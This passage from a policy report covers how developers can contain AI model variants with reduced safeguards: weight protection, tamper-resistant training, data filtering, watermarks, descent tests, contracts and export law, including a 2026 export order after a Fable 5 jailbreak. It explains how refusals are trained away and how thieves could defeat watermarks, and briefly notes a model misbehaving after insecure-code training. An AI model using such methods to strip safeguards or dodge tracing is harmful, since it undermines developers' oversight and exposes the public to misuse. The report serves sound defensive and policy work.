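Ordinary encryption protects the weights until the server decrypts them to run the model. Casper and colleagues discuss some ways to keep control after that point.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. The chips check a certificate before running the model, so a copy should not start on any other machine. Casper and colleagues think the need for specialised hardware would limit this to niche uses at best. A single government site may be one such use, since the developer and the agency can choose the chips together. But because the lock is in the chips, someone who breaks their protection and reads out the decrypted weights can run the model anywhere.

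Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted version of the right result. A developer could use it to hand over a model that stays encrypted even while it runs, and keep the ability to encrypt questions for the model to itself. A thief could then copy the files but could not ask the model anything. However, existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which is tens of thousands of times as many.

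A developer can also split the model, installing most of its layers at the customer's site and running the rest on its own server, so a copy leaked from the site would be incomplete. But Casper and colleagues say that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. Researchers don't know how much of a very large model the developer would have to hold back.

Splitting is slow too, because the two halves must exchange data for every word or part of a word that the model writes. Suppose each exchange takes 50 milliseconds:

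1,000 word parts × 0.05 seconds = 50 seconds of waiting per answer

A split model also stops working when the developer disconnects its half. This helps containment, but the Department of War has already objected to suppliers having that kind of power, and a site without outside connections could not use a split model.

Brown and colleagues examined a scrambling method meant to frustrate a thief who copies the weights slowly. Some parts of a model affect its answers only through their product. The operator can therefore multiply one part by a secret number and divide the other by it:

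(a × k) × (b ÷ k) = a × b

In a real model, a and b are large tables of weights, and k is also a table. If the operator changes k every hour, the model answers as before, but pieces a thief copied on Monday do not work with pieces copied on Tuesday.

The weakness is that the product never changes, so a thief can use it to convert every piece to a standard form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer of a small Qwen model and got useful performance after tens of training steps. Recovering the whole model at once seemed much harder. Even if the defense worked perfectly, it would not protect against someone who copied all the weights in one go. Brown and colleagues also retrained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%.

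### Training a model to resist retraining

A thief who steals the ordinary model will want to remove its refusals, which costs a few thousand dollars even for a very large model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make this harder. In one version, the developer simulates the attack during training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, checks how much the copy learned, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will learn less.

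Attempts to make safety training hard to undo have not worked well so far. Attackers can undo standard safety training within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Developers of special defences often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Developers tend to prepare their models for a narrow range of attacks, and an outsider can choose a different one. Models that last longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

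Even a large improvement might not matter much because, as Casper and colleagues point out, an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training examples could be a bigger obstacle for the attacker, but nobody knows how big.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these failures occur because most defences suppress what a model outputs now but do not control what it can learn next. The researchers took a small Qwen model that had never been trained on certain facts about 20 authors. They applied several existing methods for suppressing such facts, then fine-tuned each version on further facts about the same authors. The table gives two of the results, measured by how much of the correct answers a model can reproduce.

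| Suppression method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.112 | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| RMU | 0.032 | 0.257 | 0.225 |

Before the fine-tuning, the RMU model seemed to know far less than the NPO model, but it then learned slightly more. A developer that tested the models only before fine-tuning would have had no warning of this.

Li and colleagues' own method tries to block the learning. In simplified form, each training step changes a weight by this amount:

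change = step size × error × slope × input

The slope measures how strongly a unit in the network reacts when its input changes. Most current models use units that hardly react when their input is strongly negative, so the slope there is close to zero and training hardly changes the weights behind the unit. The method first fine-tunes a throwaway copy on a sample of the forbidden subject to find the units that take part in learning it. It then retrains the original so that the forbidden subject makes the input to those units strongly negative.

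Units that changed most in the throwaway copy also tended to change most in the real attack, when the model learned the new facts, with a correlation of about 0.6. But when the researchers blocked learning completely in the top 10% of units, the model still learned about three quarters as much as before, using the remaining units.

The full method resisted retraining better than the older ones on tests of hazardous knowledge and of facts about authors. However, Li and colleagues do not count an attack as successful if it badly damages the model's general ability. A thief who wants help with one kind of weapon might accept a model that was bad at everything else. The thief could probably also look for the blocked units and edit them directly.

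None of this can stop a thief from using the skill a customer has asked for. A security team's variant has to be good at hacking, so a leaked copy will be too. Tamper resistance is more useful for the ordinary model, which a thief would otherwise turn into a variant, and for subjects that a variant's customer doesn't need.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The developer can filter documents on a subject out of the training data. A model that never learned the subject can't provide information about it, even if someone removes the refusals.

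For biology, filtering the training data has held up better than any other change to the model. A survey by Casper and colleagues describes experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and the models then resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In one experiment, led by the survey's second author, Kyle O'Brien, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so the details of the method seem to matter. Filtering appears to work best on whole fields of science. It is less effective for narrow topics, and removing toxic text from the training data doesn't permanently stop a model from producing it.

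A filtered model can still use information it is given. In O'Brien's experiments, a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them well when given a relevant textbook or paper. A thief could supply some of the missing knowledge by giving the model documents, or the model could search the web for it. Finding and understanding the right documents takes some expertise, and researchers have not measured how much lacking it limits a filtered model.

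Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it uses the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026. The company said it did not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

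According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose as training went on, although nobody was training it to hack. The company traced this to security material in two later stages of training, removed the material from both and kept the general programming tasks. It then compared the resulting model with one trained on everything. For each task, the models received the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The scores are in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

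| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with nothing removed | 90.5% |

Removing the material cost the model 9.5 points. Without the removal, it would have gained 57.2 points on its predecessor, so the filter took away about a sixth of the gain:

(90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

Even that may overstate what is known. The four scores correspond exactly to 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, which suggests that the test had only 21 tasks. If so, the filter changed the score by only two tasks, and a difference that small could easily be luck. Moonshot also designed and ran the test.

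One likely reason for the small effect is that Moonshot filtered late in training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more of the later training. K3.1 Pro presumably kept what K3 had learned about security in its first and longest training stage, when models acquire most of their knowledge.

K3's low score might be an accident of the same kind. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers copied from Claude, which Moonshot denies. Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most hacking material out of those answers. If so, the lack of hacking material protected the model only until the next round of training, which raised its score to 81% even with the security data still filtered out.

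Filtering works best from the start of training, so a separately filtered model for each customer would mean paying for a full training run each time. A developer could afford to filter once, for the base model that all its customers share, and then use an adapter to teach the missing subject only to the variant that needs it. A stolen base model would be less dangerous, but the adapter would be much more valuable to a thief than one that only removes refusals, and just as easy to steal.

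### Relaxing one subject only

A developer can also limit the damage from a leak by removing only the safeguards that interfere with the variant's intended use. For example, if a security team's variant helps with hacking but still refuses questions about biological weapons, someone who finds a leaked copy can use it for hacking but not as a general assistant for crime.

How much the remaining refusals help depends on who obtains the copy. A curious employee or someone using a borrowed password will probably stop when the model refuses. A criminal group that has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. Against such a group, a narrow variant is much safer only if the model also lacks knowledge of the other subjects.

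Classifiers make it easy to remove safeguards for only one subject, because each classifier covers its own subject. Turning off the hacking classifier leaves the biology classifier unchanged. Fine-tuning gives the developer less control, because refusals on every subject depend on the same weights. Training a model to refuse less about hacking may also make it refuse less about other subjects.

The evidence for this is indirect. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards and that standard tests often miss the change. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, it also misbehaved on unrelated questions.

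Neither case quite matches a security variant. Insecure code is a bad example of how to behave, while a developer making a variant would train it on skilled, legitimate security work. That training might affect behavior on other subjects less, especially if it also included refusals on them. Developers would still be unwise to assume that a variant relaxed on one subject is unchanged on the rest.

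The developer can measure this by putting dangerous questions on every other subject to the model before and after the change. It needs a lot of them. Suppose the variant answers 1% of the biology questions it ought to refuse. The chance that a test of 300 questions finds no failure at all is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A test of 50 questions would miss a 1% failure rate about 60% of the time. That rate is serious when someone can rephrase a question a hundred times.

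### Marking each copy

To find out where a leaked copy came from, the developer can give each recipient a copy with a different hidden label, called a watermark, in its weights.

Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit watermark that records when and where a particular copy was in use, down to the data centre or server. To store one bit, the developer nudges a large number of weights slightly up or down in a secret pattern. Nobody can see the change in any single weight, but someone who knows the pattern can recover the bit by adding up all the nudges, because the natural variation of the weights then mostly cancels out.

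The arithmetic shows why tiny changes are enough. Let R be the number of weights that carry the bit and σ their typical variation. Brown and colleagues nudge each weight by 6σ/√R. In simplified form:

signal: R × 6σ/√R = 6σ√R

background from the weights themselves: σ√R

signal ÷ background = 6

With 10,000 weights per bit, each nudge is only 6% of the typical variation, and the total still stands out clearly. The researchers also choose the pattern so that later fine-tuning tends not to disturb it, and they add spare bits so the label stays readable if some bits flip. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on a single AI chip, so an operator could give every server its own label each time that server loads the model.

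After a round of ordinary fine-tuning, fewer than 3% of the bits had flipped, and the researchers could still read the whole label without error. This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The fine-tuning used 1.2 million tokens (word parts), while the researchers used 1 billion to repair a compressed model. They report no watermark results for a compressed and repaired copy. Compression replaces groups of weights with the nearest match from a short list, which could erase the watermark's small changes to the weights. Brown and colleagues also say they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

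Merging would weaken the mark too. If a thief averages the weights of the stolen copy with an unmarked relative's, each nudge shrinks by half and the signal falls from about 6 times the background to about 3. Averaging two customers' copies has the same effect on both labels. The developer might still be able to read them, but averaging ten copies would make each label too weak to distinguish from the background. Ten customers are unlikely to conspire to do this, but a thief with access to ten servers could do it alone.

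False alarms should be extremely rare, at least in theory. The researchers did not report a measured rate, but an unmarked model should give a random string of bits. If the developer has issued 1,000 labels, the chance that a random string matches one of them is:

1,000 ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁶

A mistake in the developer's records is far more likely than a match by chance. The developer would have to log which copy went to whom and keep that log safe for years.

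Some watermarks can be read without the weights, which is useful if a thief sells access to a stolen model without releasing the files. Casper and colleagues describe marks that consist of an unusual behaviour, such as a particular reply to a secret question, which the developer can put to a suspicious service. Other schemes hide a signal in the model's choice of words, but they depend on extra software that anyone running a stolen copy can switch off. With every type, a mark that is harder to remove tends to be easier to notice.

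### Testing whether one model descends from another

A developer that never marked its model can still check whether a suspect model was derived from it. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of separately trained models don't resemble each other in detail, but a fine-tuned copy's weights stay close to those of its parent. Casper and colleagues cite statistical tests that use this resemblance to determine whether two models were trained independently, and one project that reconstructed a family tree of models from their weights alone.

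In one simple form of the test, the developer measures how well the suspect's units match its own model's, one by one. It then shuffles the suspect's units at random 999 times and measures again. If the two models are unrelated, the original order has no reason to match better than any shuffled one, so the chance that it comes first is:

1 ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.1%

The developer can make false alarms as rare as it likes by shuffling more often. It is harder to predict how often the test will catch a real descendant, because that depends on what the thief has done to the model. Light fine-tuning barely changes the weights and should leave an obvious match. A careful thief could shuffle the model's units before publishing it, which doesn't affect its answers, and the developer would then have to work out the original order before running the test. Merging the stolen model with others would weaken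 the match.

Descent tests also cannot tell close relatives apart. If Claude Gov shares a base with a commercial Claude model, a leaked copy of Claude Gov and a stolen commercial model with its refusals removed would both show up as descendants of that base. Anthropic would need a different mark on each copy to know whether to investigate the Pentagon's contractors or its own data centres. A model distilled from the variant's answers would usually test as unrelated, because its weights come from elsewhere.

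### What tracing achieves

Tracing mainly deters people who could get into trouble for a leak. Someone like the employee who leaked Mistral's model might hesitate to leak a file that carried their employer's name. Tracing also gives the customer a reason to guard its copy, since the developer could show whose copy had leaked and take legal action.

The label shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. If Claude Gov appeared online with a contractor's label, an employee might have leaked it, or a foreign intelligence service might have broken into the contractor's network. The contractor could also argue that the developer, which knows the secret pattern, added the label afterwards. Depositing the pattern with an independent body before delivery would help settle that dispute.

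A watermark is little threat to a foreign intelligence service, because the service would not publish the stolen model and the developer would never get the chance to check it for the watermark.

Tracing cannot bring back a leaked copy that has turned up in public, even if the developer learns within an hour which site it came from. The developer can, however, close the leak at that site before delivering the next version.

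## Which contracts and laws restrict copying and onward use?

A developer that hands over a variant can write rules for it into the contract. The technical measures at a disconnected site depend on such rules. For example, the agency has to agree that nobody enters the server room alone. The developer can also use laws on trade secrets, hacking, copyright and exports, some of which bind people who did not sign the contract.

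### The clauses a single deployment needs

The contract should name the site, the machines and the people who may use the variant. Naming the user as "the Department of War" would be far too broad, since the Department's AI platform alone serves about 3 million staff. The contract should also forbid further training of the variant, the use of its answers to train other models, and copies beyond an agreed set of backups. A customer that employs contractors has to bind them to the same terms, because outsiders got into Mythos through a contractor in April 2026.

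Other clauses help the developer learn what happens at a site it cannot see. The customer agrees to log every key release and file transfer, and to let an inspector read the logs and count the copies. It also promises to report a suspected leak by a deadline, perhaps within 24 hours. The deadline should run from the first suspicion, because proof can take months. When the project ends, the customer returns or destroys every copy, including backups. A right to suspend lets the developer stop use of the variant while it investigates, without ending the contract.

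No developer has published a full contract for a reduced-safeguard variant. The table compares these clauses with the closest terms Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

| Clause | Nearest published term |
|---|---|
| Named site and users | OpenAI's military agreement covers cloud use only and leaves out the Department's intelligence agencies |
| No copies or further training | Both companies' standard terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers |
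| Logging | Anthropic stores Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days |
| Inspection | OpenAI runs its own classifiers on the Department's service and has cleared engineers on site |
| Breach notice | OpenAI's standard business terms require customers to report unauthorised use of their accounts |
| Return or destruction | None |
| Right to suspend | Anthropic may suspend customers who break its usage policy, and OpenAI may end its military contract |

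Most of these terms are for hosted services, where the customer has no copy of the model to return. The military contract language that OpenAI released mainly restricts what the model is used for, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would not stop an agency from running a second installation for a permitted purpose, although OpenAI's control of the service might. Anthropic has a greater need for clauses on copying and return, because it cannot see or switch off Claude Gov once it has delivered the model. Its contracts with the Department's suppliers may contain such clauses, but those contracts are not public.

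A contract deters copying by making a breach expensive. The developer has to prove how much it lost to claim damages, which is hard if a copy has leaked and nobody knows who has it. The two sides can agree on a sum in advance, but American courts will not enforce a sum that punishes the breach rather than reasonably estimating the loss. If the customer is a federal agency, the developer can generally sue for money but cannot get a court to order the agency to delete a copy.

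### Someone who finds a leaked copy

A contract binds only the people and organisations that agreed to it. If an engineer at the customer's site posts the variant online and a student downloads it, the developer can sue the customer, and the engineer has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. The student has promised nothing, and including a licence with the files does not change this, at least if the student never accepted it. A rival who paid the engineer to leak the model could be sued, however, because American law lets a company sue outsiders who knowingly induce someone to break a contract.

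To act against the student, the developer needs a law that applies to everyone.

### Trade secrets

In the United States, a trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of a closed model should qualify. The contract's bans on copying and rights of inspection are evidence that the developer took reasonable measures. A developer that let its customers copy a variant freely would have a weaker case against someone who stole it.

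Trade secret law covers people who steal a secret and people who acquire or use it when they know, or have reason to know, that somebody else stole it. A student who downloads a file advertised as a leaked military model has reason to know it was stolen. The developer can sue for damages and ask a court to forbid further use. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order a copy seized before its holder hears about the lawsuit.

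Trade-secret remedies weaken as copies spread, because widely known information is no longer secret. An American film-industry body sued Andrew Bunner for republishing a program that decrypts DVDs. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted the order barring him from posting it, partly because so many people had already posted the program that it was probably no longer secret. A developer whose variant had been on file-sharing networks for a month could expect the same argument, though it could still sue the person who leaked it.

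Trade-secret law also permits people to work out a secret for themselves. Someone who removes the refusals from a lawfully obtained open-weight model has taken nothing from the developer, even if the result behaves like the variant. Distillation is less clear, because the student model learns only from answers that the service gives its users. The nearest precedent involves Compulife, a software company that let the public look up insurance quotes one at a time. A competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that copying on that scale could amount to theft of a trade secret, even though each quote was public. A developer could argue the same about millions of answers from its model, but the argument would be harder to make about the thousand or so that may be enough to bring out one ability.

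Stealing trade secrets is also a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. In the leading AI case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while working with Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights, but prosecutors could use the same law for weights. Enforcement can be slow. Ding began uploading in May 2022, Google discovered the uploads more than a year and a half later, and the verdict came two years after that.

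The law does not apply to the otherwise lawful activity of government bodies. If the customer is the military, the developer could not use the law against it for copying a variant to a second base, unless the copying was unlawful for some other reason. Under a separate statute, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority can face up to a year in prison.

### Computer crime

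The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It covers an outsider who breaks into a server and copies the weights, and probably someone who logs in with a borrowed password.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers insiders poorly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. An administrator who is allowed to open the folder of weights and copies it for a friend is in much the same position. If the operator has closed the folder to that administrator, opening it anyway is a crime. Narrow permissions therefore help legally as well as technically, while a clause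 that only forbids "improper use" adds little under the Act.

A student who downloads a leaked copy of the model from a public website has not broken into any computer, so the developer cannot use hacking law against the student.

### Copyright and the LLaMA takedowns

Copyright would be the most useful law against the student, because it applies to anyone who copies a protected work, even if the work is not secret. But it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. American copyright protects original work by a human author, and although engineers choose a model's design and training data, an algorithm sets the weights. The Supreme Court also held in 1991 that effort and expense alone do not qualify a work for protection.

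A developer might have a stronger copyright claim to a variant if its staff wrote and selected the fine-tuning examples, although nobody chose the resulting weights themselves. The law against breaking encryption on copyrighted works is similarly uncertain, since it applies only if the encrypted material is copyrighted. If the US government does the copying, a copyright owner can claim compensation but cannot get an order to stop it.

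Developers can send copyright takedown notices even though it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Under American law, a website that promptly removes material after a notice is not liable for having hosted it, so most sites remove the material without first judging the claim. If the person who posted it objects, the site puts it back after 10 to 14 working days unless the developer has sued. A lawsuit might force a court to decide whether weights are protected, and the developer could lose.

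After its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites including GitHub, which removed a tool that helped people download the files. The weights were also on BitTorrent, where users share files directly with one another, so no central site could delete them. Within weeks, programmers had LLaMA running on laptops, and university researchers had published fine-tuned versions. Some of the researchers released only the difference between their weights and Meta's, to avoid distributing Meta's files. Anyone who had the leaked model could add the difference to it and recover the fine-tuned version. In July, Meta released the next version for anyone to download.

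The takedown notices did little more than make LLaMA harder for casual users to find for a while. A developer should still send them after a leak, because slightly fewer copies are made each day that there is no easy download. Like watermarks, notices are little use against a thief who keeps the files private.

### The export rule on weights

Governments can also restrict the export of model weights. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department created the first American export control specifically for them. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls.

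Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allies. The bureau also planned security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, so a variant would no longer have been controlled once a more powerful open-weight model existed.

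The rule treated variants strictly. As Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains, fine-tuning counted towards the total number of operations. For a variant of a model right at the threshold, the sum might be:

10²⁶ operations for the base model + 10²² for fine-tuning > 10²⁶

The variant would have needed a licence no matter how small the change. But a variant of an open-weight model was exempt unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 10²⁵ operations and 10% of the total.

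Companies never had to comply with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before the requirements were due to take effect. The administration did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed the control on model weights and focused the Commerce Department's effort on advanced chips, including Chinese companies' remote use of them.

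### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Between the announcement and the formal withdrawal, the department used export law against a model running on its developer's own service. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the department barring all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

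The trigger was the report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the report reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, who said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's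 Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

If Anthropic's test was fair, the bypass gave foreigners almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. But the test covered only what was in Amazon's report, and officials may also have worried about what else the technique could unlock, or about suspected Chinese access to Mythos. The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since Anthropic had already lifted that model's hacking safeguards for vetted customers.

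Bloomberg published the letter four days later, though the department had not. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence from now on, without the usual public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. The department had never used one to exclude all foreigners.

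The letter's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, though the order applied to people of every nationality. The letter also cited a provision that allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security.

The harder legal question was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This clearly covers giving an engineer source code, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. The department itself had explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone was not a release. The government could argue that a user might distil the model from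 its answers. But people can also partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as that kind of export.

Export law applies much more clearly to weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, too, access to them is probably a release. A customer that holds a variant could therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer on its staff opens the files, even if the files never leave the building. A developer that delivers weights should check the nationality of everyone on the access list.

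Because Anthropic could not check nationality, it suspended both models worldwide, and companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products lost it too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for programs that might be sending foreign employees' requests to the models automatically. The suspension did not cover every related model. According to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), some organisations, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept Mythos Preview, the April version, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access.

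Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. On 26 June the department allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use it without a licence, and lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that this letter left the ban on Fable 5 in place. The government apparently trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted classifiers on a model open to the public. Such a list is closer to a "named users" clause than anything in the published contracts.

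The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's new classifier dealt with the Amazon technique, but it was still unclear what, if anything, the company had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Fable 5 became available worldwide again, so the department must have dropped its demand to exclude them.

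No court ruled on the order, so the department could issue a similar one again. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The November rule on chips nonetheless regulates remote access, even though that bill had not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export.

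The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models itself. A similar order about a variant on a customer's servers could make it illegal to send the weights abroad, but it would work only if the customer obeyed it. It would not affect a copy that had already left the country.

### What state laws and the EU code require

Laws on the most advanced models impose a more routine duty to protect the weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety plan that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text.

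The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply with a modest plan. It also does not define "unreleased". A helpful-only model inside a laboratory surely counts as unreleased. A variant delivered to one customer probably does too, because the public cannot get it, but the developer could argue otherwise.

Two other provisions affect variants. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. These summaries should cover helpful-only models. The developer must also publish a report when it gives outsiders a "substantially modified" version of a model, unless their main purpose is to test it. It may redact parts of the report for national security.

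The reporting duty is narrow. Developers must report unauthorised access to the weights, or copying of them, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a helpful-only model and used it quietly, the developer would not normally have to report it under this heading. Developers have 15 days to report a theft that does cause an injury, and the weights could have spread widely by then.

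An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, on the State Senate's website, had a broader rule than California's. It counted theft, accidental release or escape of the weights as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's condition. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the state amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and it can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

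Illinois followed with SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to publish a safety plan, including protection of weights, begins in January 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists "certain" unauthorised access to weights among the reportable incidents. Illinois modelled much of the act on the other two laws, so the injury condition probably applies there too. The act's independent audits may be more useful for containment, because auditors must examine the developer's internal controls whether or not anything has leaked.

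The European Union's rules are stricter on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately and report serious incidents. The EU presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups not working for a state. They must report a serious security breach, including the copying of weights, within five days.

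| Rule | In force | When developers must report copied weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | If it results in death or injury | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | If it results in death or injury | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Probably the same | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, for signatories | If it is a serious security breach | 5 days |

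The EU code's security commitment stops applying to a model once a more capable one can be downloaded, which is a reasonable limit for ageing variants. The AI Act leaves a larger gap because it does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A variant that a developer makes for an American agency and never offers in Europe is probably outside the Act anyway. The American state laws have no such general exemption, but their definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities.

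### Does removing safeguards make the customer a regulated developer?

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a customer that fine-tunes a variant on site takes on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the customer cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model in the most capable class is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

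Removing refusals comes nowhere near this. Anthropic needed about 2,200 GPU-hours to weaken the refusals of GLM-5.3. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, a generous assumption, the total would be:

2,200 × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

threshold: 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The customer's training would use about 1/400 of the threshold amount of computing power, and a customer that only switched off a classifier would do no training. On these figures alone, the customer would remain a user. The Commission chose computing power as a sign that someone had significantly changed a model's abilities or risks, but it is a very poor sign of changes to refusals, since a change that takes little computing power can make a model far more dangerous. The guidelines describe the threshold as indicative, so the Commission could treat a drastic change differently.

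California's law has the same result but uses a different test. A company counts as the developer of a frontier model only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, and a customer that adds some fine-tuning does not meet that threshold.

### Duties before and after a leak

Only some of these rules require anybody to do anything before the weights have gone.

| Rule | Before a leak | After a leak | Whom it binds |
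|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Bans on copying, logs, inspections | Notice, damages, suspension | The customer and contractors that accept the terms |
| Trade-secret law | No direct duty, but precautions help in court | Lawsuits, seizure, prison | Thieves and people who knowingly use stolen weights |
| Hacking law | None | Prosecution | Intruders and some insiders |
| Copyright | None | Takedown notices | People who copy or post the weights, if copyright covers them |
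| Export controls | A licence, where one applies | Penalties | Anyone who exports the weights |
| State laws | A published security plan | Reports, mostly after an injury | The developer |
| EU code | A stated security goal | Reports within five days | Developers that signed |

The state laws and the EU code require the developer to protect weights, but they place no such duty on a customer that holds a variant on its own servers, even though the customer's copy may be the easiest to steal. The developer can impose that duty only through the contract, for example by requiring the customer to meet RAND's SL3 and to let an outsider check that it does.

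## Can a government order such a variant and keep it to one use?

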